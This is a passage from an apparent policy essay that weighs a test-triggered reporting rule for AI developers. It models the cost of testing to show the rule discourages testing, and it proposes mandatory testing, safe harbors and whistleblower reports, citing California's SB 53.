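A lighter design would leave testing to developers and require a report only if a test showed a dangerous ability. A small company that found its model could help with a biological weapon would have to tell the government, regardless of the model's training compute. The rule would cost regulators little, and developers of harmless models would have nothing to file. It would cover small models whose developers were able and willing to test them.

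Its weakness is that it discourages testing. If a test costs c, has a probability p of producing a reportable result, and such a result brings duties costing K, the developer's expected cost is:

c + p × K

If a test costs $10,000 and has a 2% chance of a bad result that leads to $5 million in later costs, testing has an expected cost of $110,000, most of it from the legal duty. A developer that doesn't test pays nothing. Some developers would test anyway to protect their reputation or satisfy customers, but the least careful ones would have the strongest reason not to.

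Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring an automated test before release, paid for by the government for small developers. They could also shield developers that report promptly from some penalties, and extend the reporting duty to results a developer should have found, not only those it did find. Reports from outside researchers and whistleblowers would add a further check. SB 53 already encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models, so making these reports compulsory and extending the requirement to other companies would be a fairly small step in California.

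With a required test, this design would cover the example student even if nobody knew its teacher or compute. It would fail if the student passed the test by mistake, if users later added abilities that the test hadn't measured, or if an anonymous developer uploaded it. For an open-weight model, the government would also have to receive a report early enough to respond before release.
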